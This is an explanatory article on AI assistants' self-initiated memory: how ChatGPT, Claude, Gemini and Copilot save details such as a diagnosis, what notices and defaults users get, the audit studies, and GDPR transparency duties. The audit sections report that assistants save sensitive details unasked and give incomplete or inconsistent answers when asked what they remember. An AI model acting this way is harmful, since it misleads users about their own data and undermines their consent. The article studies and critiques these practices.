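# How AI assistants should tell users what they do on their own: notices, defaults and consent

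## How assistants save memories and what they tell their users

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three can keep information about a user from one conversation and use it in later ones, which the companies call *memory*. Assistants save some information because the user asks them to, but they also save details, such as a job, a child or an illness, that the user mentioned while asking about something else. Saving a detail without being asked is a *self-initiated action*, meaning something an assistant does that affects the user and that the user did not ask for.

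Companies that build AI assistants have to decide how to tell users what the assistants do on their own, whether the settings that allow these actions are on or off by default, and what users must understand before their permission counts as consent. These decisions matter most for a *novice user*, someone who does not yet know that an assistant can remember, infer or act without being asked.

Suppose a woman who is new to assistants asks one for dinner ideas and mentions that she has just found out she has diabetes. The assistant suggests some meals and also saves the diagnosis.

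### From a remark to a memory

The language model inside an assistant retains nothing between conversations by itself. It produces each reply from the text that the surrounding software gives it. For the diagnosis to come up again in a later conversation, the software has to save it and include it in that text. The simplest design does this in four steps.

1. The woman sends her message. It contains a request (dinner ideas) and a fact (diabetes), and nothing in it marks the fact as something to keep.
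2. While producing the reply, the model also generates an instruction to store something. A phrase like "remember this" makes that likely, but the model can do it without any such phrase.
3. The software writes an entry, perhaps "has diabetes", to a store attached to her account. The entry is shorter than what she wrote. It has lost the word "just", and it has lost the fact that she only brought the illness up to get a recipe.
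4. Weeks later she opens a new conversation and asks how to bake a birthday cake. The software adds the entry to the text that the model receives, and the model suggests a cake without sugar. The cake was for her nephew.

In step 2, the assistant acts on its own. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the post that introduced the feature, explains that users can ask ChatGPT to remember something specific or let it pick up details itself. The user notices the effect in step 4, often with no indication of what caused it. Memories can also affect more than the reply. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to word a web search. A restaurant search could then include details that hint at the diagnosis.

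On ChatGPT, a saved memory can also remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the same rule for Claude. By contrast, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers published with it tell users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using it. A Gemini user who assumes that deleting a chat is also enough on ChatGPT or Claude would be wrong.

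### Entries and profiles

The four steps produce a *saved memory*, a separate written entry that the user can find in a list and delete. The other method is *background synthesis*, in which a process reads past chats and rewrites a profile of the user outside any conversation. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming". *Dreaming*, the announcement of the current system, gives the example of a trip. The profile at first contains "You're going to Singapore in July". After the trip, the process changes this to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without the user typing anything.

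Suppose the woman asks about dinner one week, a blood sugar reading the next, and comfortable shoes the week after. A process that reads all three chats could write that she "is worried about complications of diabetes", even though she never said so in any of them.

When an assistant saves an entry, it can tell the user in one line under the reply, because the software has the exact wording, the time and the remark that prompted it, and the user is looking at the screen. Background synthesis is harder to report. It may run while the user is asleep and change ten sentences at once, and a sentence may not come from any single remark. A company could still send a message every time the profile changed, but if the profile changes constantly, users would get a stream of messages about small rewordings. A log of changes is more workable. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026)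 reports that users can check the history of changes to what Gemini has stored. But a log only helps people who open it, and a novice has no reason to.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic changed their assistants' memory in opposite directions, which is evidence against the idea that the technology is moving towards synthesis and that announcing each save belongs to an earlier stage. OpenAI moved from entries towards synthesis in June, and Anthropic moved the other way in August. Claude's older memory condensed past conversations into a summary and updated it every 24 hours, while the new one writes to a set of short topic files during the conversation. These files are not quite single entries, since a later save can change an existing file. But each save again happens at a definite moment while the user is present, so Anthropic can again announce it.

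### Why a novice depends on the default, the notice and its salience

A *default* is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. The woman has never opened the settings page, so the default applies to her.

A *notice* is a message that tells the user about an action before, during or after it. *Salience* is how strongly information draws attention when it matters. A small grey line beneath a list of recipes is a notice, but a user choosing a recipe may never look at it.

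*Consent* is permission. It is *meaningful consent* when the person gives it freely, understands what she is permitting, and can refuse or withdraw it.

An experienced user knows that memory exists, so she can look for it whatever the company tells her. A novice doesn't know to look, so the default determines what happens to a diagnosis she shares before she knows she has a choice. A notice is her most likely way of finding out, but it only works if it is prominent enough for her to read it. Until she knows that the assistant saves memories, she cannot consent to it.

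The tools that the companies recommend for private matters are for users who know in advance that they are about to say something private. OpenAI and Google suggest a temporary chat, which leaves no memories behind. Anthropic offers an "incognito" chat and a switch that turns memory off for one conversation, but the user has to flip the switch before sending the first message. The woman with diabetes was asking about dinner, and she was already in an ordinary chat by the time her illness came up.

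### What OpenAI has told ChatGPT users since 2024

OpenAI has changed its disclosure more often than its competitors, and it has left the clearest record of doing so.

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of its users on 13 February 2024 and launched the feature that April. From the first test, users could ask ChatGPT what it had stored, delete entries and switch memory off. OpenAI wrote that it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from storing sensitive information, such as health details, unprompted. Under that policy the assistant should not have saved the diabetes diagnosis unless the woman asked, though OpenAI did not guarantee that its steps would work.

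On 5 September 2024, when memory was available on the free plan and the main paid ones, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would now let users know when it updated a memory. The words "Memory updated" appeared in the conversation, and a user who hovered over them could click through to "Manage memories", review the full list and remove what she did not want. OpenAI said that feedback from the earlier test had prompted the change. The notice was good because it appeared right after the remark, where the user was already reading, and led to the delete button. But the wording did not show what had been saved, such as the user's diabetes, and someone who had never heard that assistants have a memory might well take it for a technical status line.

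On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to all of a user's past conversations. ChatGPT now had two kinds of memory, each with its own switch: saved memories, and "chat history", which OpenAI described as insights gathered from past chats. The company has since called this the first version of dreaming. When OpenAI announced it, the company pointed users to the switches and suggested that they ask ChatGPT what it knew about them, but did not mention any message that would appear when the system formed a new insight. The "Memory updated" message therefore covered only part of what ChatGPT kept. In June 2025 free users got a lighter version, with short-term continuity between conversations.

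OpenAI's definitions of saved memories do not help a beginner, because they differ. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* defines them as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The main help page also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context, where that behaviour is available. A novice who read only the narrower definition would conclude that her diagnosis could not be among her saved memories, since she never asked ChatGPT to remember it.

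The current system arrived in early June 2026, first for paying subscribers in the United States, according to the technology news site Thurrott. OpenAI's reasons for introducing it are sensible. Saved memories went stale and depended on strong cues, and the company wrote that using them could feel like talking to someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten the rest. OpenAI measures the system against three goals for a good memory: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences, and staying current as time passes. All three concern the quality of the answers, and OpenAI's measures don't include whether users know what ChatGPT has stored about them.

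The new system introduced the *memory summary*, a page that gives the user an overview of what ChatGPT remembers. She can correct it, add to it, and give instructions about which topics ChatGPT should bring up. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Tom's Guide included this limitation in the headline of *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, with the words "OpenAI admits you can't see all of it". If the summary for the woman with diabetes doesn't mention her diagnosis, the diagnosis may still be stored, and only an audit of the stored data could settle whether it is.

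Some established users disliked the change. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one of them wrote that they had used the old entries as "a lightweight configuration layer" and had stayed with ChatGPT largely because of them. The thread is weak evidence about users in general, because forum threads like this attract annoyed people and these users are experts. But they did lose a list that kept every item in full, in fixed wording.

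As of October 2026, the help page does not describe a message at each save. People who have switched back to the older list of entries, which OpenAI still offers on some accounts, may still see the old message, but the company does not mention it there either. The policy on health has also become harder to find. In 2024, OpenAI wrote of steering ChatGPT away from health details. It may well still do this, but the current page instead warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and advises them to review their settings and use a temporary chat.

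### What the "Sources" display shows

Instead of telling users when it saves a memory, ChatGPT can now show them when it uses what it has saved. A label called "Sources" may appear below a reply that drew on personal context. Opening the label can show which past chat, saved memory, custom instruction (a standing direction the user has written), file or connected email contributed to the reply. Depending on the type of source, the user can then open it, correct or delete it, or mark it as irrelevant.

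The woman puzzled by the sugarless birthday cake could have opened "Sources" and seen that the idea came from the dinner conversation. A display like this also suits background synthesis well, because it can appear with every personalised reply, even if there was no distinct moment when the assistant saved a memory.

Labeling the replies that draw on saved memories has two limits. OpenAI cautions that "Sources" may not show every factor that shaped a response. The more serious limit for a novice is timing. If she mentions her illness, she may not learn that the assistant saved her diagnosis until weeks later, when the memory first affects a labeled reply, and she may never learn of it. The label explains the reply well enough, but it comes too late to give her a say in whether the memory is saved.

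To remove the diagnosis properly, she has to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which she first mentioned it, then check the summary, her archived chats, her files and any connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days after that. The "Don't mention this again" option in the summary reduces future references to the information but leaves the original source where it was. If she chose it, she would see fewer signs of her diagnosis and might reasonably believe it had gone. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary but keeps her past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns memory on again.

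### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

By default, personal Claude accounts have memory on but do not save sensitive topics such as health, race, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* set out this rule in August 2026, and the company's help page still had it in November. If the woman mentions her diabetes to Claude on a new account, the assistant should leave it out of memory. The first time this happens, a notice appears in the chat with the option to switch sensitive topics on. This is close to the ideal moment for a novice to learn that Claude has a memory, because the notice responds to something she has just said and appears before Claude has saved the sensitive part.

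If she switches the setting on, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something on one of these topics. Claude does not save these topics on phone apps too old to show the notice. If she later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it saved. Whatever she chooses, Claude keeps a few kinds of information out of memory, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

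Anthropic describes no notice for ordinary saves, and its list of what Claude ordinarily keeps includes the people and places in a user's work and life. When a user switches memory off for a single chat in a browser or the desktop app, a crossed-out icon appears next to the title. Chats with memory on have no icon, so the only users who see one are those who already know about memory and have just turned it off.

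Anthropic has changed its memory defaults since the launch. In August, memory was off for each member of a company or team account until that person turned it on. In most organisations created on or after 31 October 2026, memory is on by default.

Li (2026) reports in *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* that Google extended Gemini's use of past chats to free users in February 2026, everywhere except Europe. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, written for Canada, and its *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* both state that the setting is on by default. Gemini also prompts users to turn on Personal Intelligence, the brand name for its personalisation features, and they can answer "Not now". According to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, the use of past chats has a separate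 switch, which stays on even after that answer. A new user who taps "Not now" could reasonably think she has declined both.

Google does not exclude health information from Gemini's Memory. It states that when Memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from the user's chats to personalise her experience. Google also names consent as its legal ground for Memory under EU and UK data protection law, which is hard to reconcile with a British announcement that the setting is on by default.

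For a long time, Gemini showed users little about what it remembered. They could ask it whether it had drawn on past chats. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older Google help page, describes a label, "Your saved info", that usually appeared beneath a reply if Gemini had used something the user had asked it to save. Google acknowledged that the label was occasionally wrong. In November 2026, Google added a memory summary, which sorts what Gemini has stored into categories such as relationships, work and interests. The summary is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country.

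Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tried the new page. The summary can include health details, and it draws on connected apps as well as chats. Asking Gemini what it remembered gave inconsistent and sometimes incomplete answers, which matters because a beginner is likely to try that first. Ellis then had Gemini delete the fact that she owned two cats. A pop-up confirmed the change, and afterwards Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats. This is one reporter's test with a harmless fact, but a similar record about diabetes would reveal most of what the user wanted to delete.

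Microsoft sells two products under the name Copilot. According to Microsoft's privacy FAQ, the consumer version remembers details such as a user's name, interests and goals, but not "demographic or other sensitive data". Users can view and delete saved memories in the settings. *Enable or Disable Copilot Personalization and Memory*, a tutorial on an independent Windows forum, says that memory is on by default, but this is weaker evidence than a statement from Microsoft. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, Microsoft's own documentation for administrators confirms that memory is on by default. In 2025 Microsoft described a "subtle" signal, the words "Memory updated", that appears under a reply when the assistant has stored something.

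The table sets the consumer products side by side. The dates are those of the evidence.

| Assistant | Does memory start on? | Does a message announce each save? | How does it treat sensitive topics? | Can users see everything it stores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (October 2026) | Apparently yes: OpenAI wrote in 2025 of users who had "opted out" | OpenAI describes no such message; it introduced one in 2024 | They can enter memory if the user shares them | No. The summary may omit details |
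| Claude, personal plans (November 2026) | Yes | Only for sensitive topics, after the user has switched them on | Not stored unless the user switches them on; a few never stored | Yes, according to Anthropic: all of it is under "Topics" |
| Gemini (October and November 2026; default from announcements earlier in the year) | Yes in the UK and Canada, according to Google | Google mentions none in its account of Memory | Gemini may use them | In part. There is an editable summary, officially for US subscribers |
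| Microsoft Copilot, consumer version (May to September 2026) | Yes, according to a forum tutorial | Unclear; the version for organisations has a signal | Not stored, according to Microsoft | Users can view saved memories; whether that is everything is unclear |

Claude protects the woman with diabetes best in this comparison, but that protection depends on the software recognising sensitive topics. "I have diabetes" is an easy case. Anthropic's own example is a gluten allergy, which it counts as sensitive even though it comes up in a conversation about recipes. But people also mention illnesses indirectly. If she had written only that she no longer cooks with sugar and needs to eat at regular hours, the assistant could have saved that as an everyday preference without notifying her, and anyone reading the entry could reasonably guess why.

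## Comparing what is stored with what users can see

To judge what an assistant tells the woman about her diagnosis, we need to know what it stored. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary on its memory page can omit details, so if the diagnosis isn't listed there, a reader can't tell whether it was omitted or never stored.

A company can compare what it stores with what users can see by reading its own database. Outside researchers can ask real users to request copies of their data and donate them, or they can open test accounts, mention details about invented people and see what comes back.

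Donated data shows how an assistant treated real people, but it contains only what the company handed over. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found that online services vary greatly in how much they hand over. With test accounts, researchers know every fact the assistant received, which is why *MemAudit* (2026), a test of assistants' long-term memory, uses invented users. But *MemAudit* also reports that when a fact isn't returned, the assistant may never have saved it, or the scoring may have gone wrong.

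### What donated data showed about ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used this right of access to collect 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four EU countries. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, explained how to request the data from OpenAI, and paid five dollars for the conversations. Since people donated conversations they had already had, the study had little chance to influence what they typed. Health was the most common topic, at about 10% of conversations, so a remark like the woman's is not unusual.

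In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the memories of 80 of these people. Whenever ChatGPT saved a memory, it called an internal tool named "bio", which left a record in the exported file. The researchers searched for these records and traced each one to the text of the entry and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

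Users had asked for 84 of the entries, or 4%. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a detectable request. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries, and it found personal data in 28% and *special category data* in 7%. Special category data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, includes information about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Health information was the most common kind.

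Of the participants, 54% had at least one special category entry and 35% had one about health. These must be percentages of the 65 people with memories, because the study also reports that 91% of participants had an entry with personal data, and 91% of all 80 would be 73 people, more than had any memories. So about 35 people had a special category entry.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page still online in September 2026, which states that the company trains ChatGPT not to remember health details and other sensitive information unless the user explicitly asks. If GPT-4o labelled the entries correctly, 7% of the 2,050, or about 144, were sensitive. Even if all 84 requests concerned sensitive information, users seem not to have asked for about 60 of these entries.

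The entries were mostly accurate. GPT-4o compared them with each user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from it, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. The study's headline accuracy figure, 84%, is less informative because it is the average share of an entry's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history, which includes ChatGPT's own earlier memories. The share falls to 47% when entries are compared only with the message that triggered them. When one participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The inference is fair, but it meant that ChatGPT stored health information about him from a question about food.

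Dash and colleagues also built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT would save from a message and suggests a less revealing wording. It changed "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, two of the researchers judged nearly all the new wordings more private and found that around nine in ten still got a useful answer. The woman could have asked for dinners that suit people with diabetes without mentioning herself. But someone who has never heard of ChatGPT's memory feature has no reason to install such a tool.

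### How far the figures hold

The 96% figure comes from searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "store". This method can miss requests phrased in other ways, and the keywords that the study lists are English, while 30 of the 65 people mostly wrote in another language. It can also count a message as a request when "store" only refers to a grocery store. Still, users could have requested most of the entries only if the search missed more than 900 requests, which is very unlikely. The figure does not measure how many entries users would have objected to.

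The labels are less reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. That 26% disagreement is nearly as large as the share of entries GPT-4o labelled as containing personal data, which was 28%. On this evidence alone, the true share could be well above or below 28%, and the special category figures have the same problem.

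The 28% figure appears too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identified or identifiable person as personal data, even if it doesn't include a name. OpenAI keeps the entries in users' accounts, and the files it sent to participants included profile details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI can therefore connect "User likes Nirvana", one of the entries in the study, to a particular person, but GPT-4o was given the entries without the accounts.

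In the same study, GPT-4o found a wish, feeling, belief or other mental state, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, in 52% of the entries. Most of these presumably describe the account holder, which would make far more than 28% of all entries personal data. The exceptions would be entries that are not about a real person, such as a note that an apparently fictional character had become a creative director.

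The EU is discussing a narrower definition of personal data. Under a draft text from the Council of the EU (2026), information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person. This would probably make no difference here, because OpenAI has the means.

Labelling entries one at a time also hides what they reveal together. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella labelled ChatGPT memories separately, then combined each person's entries to estimate how easily the whole profile would identify them. An entry such as "has diabetes" describes millions of people, but combined with a small town and an unusual job, it may describe only one person.

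The data also predate the current memory system. Participants donated their data between July 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI replaced the earlier system in June 2026. The count of 2,050 does not include anything from background synthesis, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025.

### A second count, of health details

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) reports a similar analysis of a larger group. It used 179,057 conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated in February. The files contained 7,051 memories from 766 of these people. The researchers searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors, and still found no request behind 95% of the entries. A keyword search has the same basic weakness in any language, but the use of English keywords evidently did not produce the 96%.

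The study's main finding on health needs careful interpretation. The model labelled 41% of the entries as containing health disclosures, but 62% of those disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation, which the study counts because they can give context to a medical question. Another 17% concerned habits such as diet and exercise. The remaining categories, which include symptoms, stigmatised conditions and the names of clinics, account for 8.5% of all entries. The health labels also conflict with the model's risk scores. The model gave 82% of the entries the lowest score, meant for text without personal health data, so at least 1,600 entries received both that score and a health label.

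Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. One of their examples, with details altered to protect the user, is an entry stating that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", which could remain long after the cough has gone. The examples make the problem plausible, but the study does not measure how common it is. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16% of the health-related conversations but only 4% of the health-related memories, which suggests some restraint in what is saved. OpenAI's training may well reduce the number of health details that ChatGPT saves, but it clearly doesn't stop all of them.

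In their own informal check of ChatGPT, the researchers also found that it did not show the "Memory updated" message every time it saved something. According to the help page about *Your Year with ChatGPT*, however, users will be told about each saved memory.

Studies like these may become harder to carry out. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, ChatGPT's current export no longer contains memory entries. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025), the European Commission has also proposed letting companies reject access requests made for purposes other than data protection, and unspecified requests for all of a person's data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, warns that companies could also delay such requests or charge for them. Under the proposal, companies could easily turn away people who request their data to donate it to researchers.

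### What five assistants stored and showed

Researchers who use test accounts do not depend on what a company chooses to export. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) used free test accounts in June and July 2026 to audit ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Replika, a companion chatbot.

The researchers invented two people and worked with 83 kinds of personal detail, covering health, money, family and eight other categories. They chose unusual values that an assistant could not easily guess. In automated conversations, the invented people mentioned these details while asking for everyday help, such as with an email, but never asked the assistant to remember anything.

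The researchers deleted the chats to isolate the memories, then looked for each detail in three ways. They read the memory page if there was one, asked the assistant a general question about what it remembered, and asked about each detail by name. They counted a detail as stored if any of these methods found it. In another test, they also deleted the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again.

The table gives the results for these ordinary conversations. The counts of details are calculated from the study's percentages. For Replika, the number stored and the share before deletion are calculated from the published averages.

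| Assistant | Details stored, of 83 | Details on the memory page | Direct questions that revealed the detail, before deleting memories | Direct questions that revealed it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 10% | 1% |

On average, direct questions revealed 42% of the 83 details and the memory pages showed 21%, so the pages showed only half as many. The difference is 21.2 percentage points, or about 18 details. The study's abstract rounds this to "around 20%", which a reader could easily misread as meaning that the pages leave out only a fifth of what the assistants store.

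The average also combines very different results. After the ordinary conversations, Copilot's memory page was empty, although Copilot could answer questions about 29 of the details. Claude's average gap was zero because its page and the direct questions each turned up 21 details. But all the checks together found 26, so at least five were missing from the page.

A beginner would probably ask "What do you remember about me?", but that question missed most of the stored details. ChatGPT mentioned 26 of the 67 details it had stored, and Claude 5 of 26. Asking about a detail by name worked better, but not reliably. ChatGPT revealed 59 details at least once, yet only 35% of its answers contained the detail in question. Some indirect and manipulative requests brought out details that direct questions had missed. For example, Copilot denied having one invented person's birth date, then gave it in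 reply to a different kind of request.

In a second round, the invented people pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this". Copilot then stored 54 details, up from 33, and Claude stored 39, up from 26. Copilot's memory page, empty before, now listed 33 details. The software apparently treated many of the pasted phrases as instructions, though they were not meant that way. A keyword search like the one Dash and colleagues used could count such entries as requests, which would make even their 4% too high.

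The results on deletion are worrying but less certain. After the researchers had deleted everything they could, ChatGPT still revealed that one invented person had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. For Copilot, deletion made almost no difference after the ordinary conversations, but in the round with pasted text the share of revealing answers fell from 33% to 2%. Such a large difference suggests that timing or chance played a part. The researchers also waited only two days after deletion. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to take effect, and allows up to 30 days to delete what it has derived from past chats when a user turns that feature off. The audit shows that details can resurface after two days, which matters to users who believe they have deleted them, but it cannot show that the companies keep them permanently.

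The study used only two invented people, and the products have changed since. Anthropic has replaced Claude's memory and begun leaving out sensitive topics by default, and Google has added a memory summary to Gemini. The researchers deleted ChatGPT's memories through the list of saved memories, which suggests that their free accounts had not yet received ChatGPT's new memory system.

### Auditing the diabetes example

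A company, a journalist or a consumer group can combine the two methods to find out what happened to the woman's diagnosis.

1. Open two new accounts on the same plan, leave the settings alone, and write down the date and the version of the app. On one account, an invented woman asks for dinner ideas and mentions that she has just found out she has diabetes. Include something the assistant could not guess, such as the exact date of the diagnosis. On the other account, she asks for the same dinner and leaves out the illness.
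2. Record the screen during both chats. Note whether a message about memory appears, when it appears, and whether it mentions the diagnosis.
3. Read the memory page the same day and again a week later, because background synthesis may take time. Keep screenshots. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, points out that users see what a memory store contains at one moment, but not what the system has discarded.
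4. Test the memory in new chats. Ask for a birthday cake first, then ask what the assistant remembers, and only then ask about diabetes by name, since that question could itself create a memory. On ChatGPT, a temporary chat avoids this problem: according to OpenAI, it can use existing memories but does not create or update any. Repeat each question several times. If the second account also gets a cake without sugar, the cake proves nothing.
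5. Download the account's data and search it for the diagnosis, its date and paraphrases such as "avoids sugar". OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a viewer that can search the exported conversations, but a match there shows only that the company kept the chat. Send a separate access request that names saved memories and any profile drawn from past chats.
6. Delete the memory and the original chat as the company instructs. Repeat the cake request and the questions after two days, and again after the company's stated deletion period has passed.

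If the assistant gives the date of the diagnosis in a new chat, it has kept the information somewhere. If it doesn't, the diagnosis may still be stored, and only a search of the company's own database can rule that out. A company running this audit should search its database to see what it holds and use the test account to see what a user can find out.

Each mismatch calls for a different repair. If the assistant brings up the diagnosis in a chat but the memory page does not list it, the page is incomplete. If the page lists it but no message appeared during the dinner conversation, nothing prompted the woman to look there. If the assistant still brings it up after the deletion period, the company has to fix the deletion, since a clearer notice would only describe a control that does not work. The test is worth repeating with a woman who never names her illness and writes only that she no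 longer cooks with sugar.

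## What data-protection law says users must be told, and when permission is needed

If the woman lives in the EU, the GDPR covers her assistant even when an American company runs it, because the law applies to any company that offers services to people there. Saving her diagnosis is *processing*, the GDPR's word for almost anything a company does with personal data. The company needs a *legal basis* for it, one of the six grounds on which the GDPR allows processing, and telling her about the processing doesn't provide one. Whichever ground the company relies on, it must also tell her clearly what it does with her data.

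### What the company has to tell her

Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires companies to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to be able to demonstrate that they do. It does not define "transparently". The most detailed official interpretation is the *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines in 2018. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they come from the authorities that investigate companies.

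The Working Party stresses that people should not be surprised by how a company uses their data. They should be able to work out in advance what it will do with the data and what will follow. The woman who got a sugarless cake recipe for her nephew could not do this. Where processing is complex, technical or unexpected, the Working Party wants companies to state its most important consequences separately and unambiguously. For an assistant's memory, "What you mention today can change the answers you get months from now" comes much closer to this than "We store information from your chats", which does not state the consequences.

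Article 12 adds that the information must be concise, intelligible, easy to reach and in clear and plain language. The Working Party gives "We may use your personal data to offer personalised services" as an example of wording that fails. That sentence would fit on almost any assistant's settings page, but a reader can't tell from it what the personalisation consists of. In one of the good examples, a shop tells customers that it keeps their purchase history and uses it to suggest other products, so they learn which data the shop keeps and why.

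The Working Party also tells companies to avoid words like "may", "might" and "some" unless they can show they had no alternative. Google's statement that Gemini "may" use sensitive information from chats and OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "may" use remembered details to word a web search both look weak by this standard. The companies have a partial excuse, since the model selects what to save during each conversation and nobody can list the entries in advance. But they can still describe the practice in definite terms, for example: "We keep details you mention about your health, such as a diagnosis, and use them in later conversations."

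The Working Party considers information intelligible if an average member of the intended audience would understand it. The audience for a free assistant that anyone can open includes many beginners. If a company isn't sure whether they understand the wording, the Working Party suggests testing it on a panel of users.

"Easy to reach" means that the person does not have to search for the information. In an app, the Working Party says it should never be more than two taps away. The Working Party also lists a chatbot among the ways to provide the information, so an assistant could explain its own memory when the woman asks. This works for the general rules but badly for her own data, because the *FORGETMENOT* audit found that asking an assistant what it remembers failed to reveal most of what it had stored.

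### Data she typed and data the assistant inferred

When a company collects data directly from a person, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell her at that time who it is, why it processes the data and on what legal basis, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights she has. If the data come from somewhere else, Article 14 gives the company a reasonable period of at most a month to inform her, or less if it uses the data to communicate with her or passes the data to someone else.

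The diagnosis falls under Article 13 because she typed it, even though she only wanted a recipe. A case about ticket inspectors shows why her intention makes no difference. The Swedish authority fined a Stockholm transport company for several breaches of the GDPR after it equipped its inspectors with body cameras. The company's duties depended on whether the cameras collected data "from" the passengers, who had handed over nothing. The EU's Court of Justice decided that only the source of the data matters, according to *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. Article 13 applies if the company gets the data directly from the person, whether she provided it knowingly or the company only observed her.

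The cameras recorded throughout each shift and soon overwrote the footage unless someone chose to keep it (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*). The duty to inform passengers still began when the filming did. By analogy, the duty to inform the woman begins when she sends her message, even if the assistant saves the memory later.

It is harder to tell which article covers inferences. With a profile entry such as "is worried about complications of diabetes", the user supplied the underlying information, but the company's software generated the entry. In an earlier Hungarian case about Covid-19 immunity certificates, summarised by DataGuidance, the Court applied an exception in Article 14 to all data that an organisation has not collected directly from the person, including data it generated itself. A company could therefore argue that its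 inferences fall under Article 14 and that it has up to a month to tell the user about them.

Article 13 seems to fit better than Article 14 when the inference comes entirely from the user's own messages. A&O Shearman describes the generated data covered by Article 14 as data generated from what third parties supplied. In the Stockholm case, the Court was also worried that a company could film people and tell them only afterwards. A company could delay its notice in much the same way if rewording a user's remarks were enough to bring them under Article 14. But neither case involved a profile drawn from a person's own chats, so the question remains open.

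Which article applies may make little practical difference. The Working Party wants a company that plans to create inferred data to state that purpose, and the categories of data it will infer, when it collects the original data. Even under Article 14, the company would probably not get the full extra month. It must inform the woman by the time it first uses the inference to communicate with her, and an assistant's reply that draws on the inference arguably counts as such a communication. A careful company would tell her from the start that the assistant draws conclusions about her health and worries, and would show her each conclusion before it affects an answer.

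Article 14 clearly applies to information about people other than the user. If a user mentions that her sister has diabetes, the assistant may save that fact about someone who has never used it. The company does not have to inform the sister if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and it usually has no way to reach her. It must still protect her interests, for example by publishing the information it would have given her, and the simplest protection is not to save the fact that she has diabetes.

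### Whether a privacy policy at sign-up is enough

The company could reasonably reply that it told the woman everything when she opened her account. The Working Party expects free services to provide the Article 13 information before a person signs up, and the article does not require a company to repeat information the person already has. If the policy clearly described memory, the company has met at least part of its duty. But the lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in *Information to Be Provided Where Data Are Collected from the Data Subject* that the exception for information a person already has, the only exception in the article itself, must be read narrowly.

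Someone who joined ChatGPT in 2023 could not have read about its memory feature when they signed up, because OpenAI only began testing it in February 2024. Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company to inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose. For significant changes, the Article 29 Working Party wants companies to send a message devoted to the change, such as an email or a pop-up, well before it takes effect. The message should also explain how the change will probably affect users. The Working Party considers it unfair merely to tell people to check the policy regularly. A blog post about a new memory system doesn't reach novices, because they don't follow such news.

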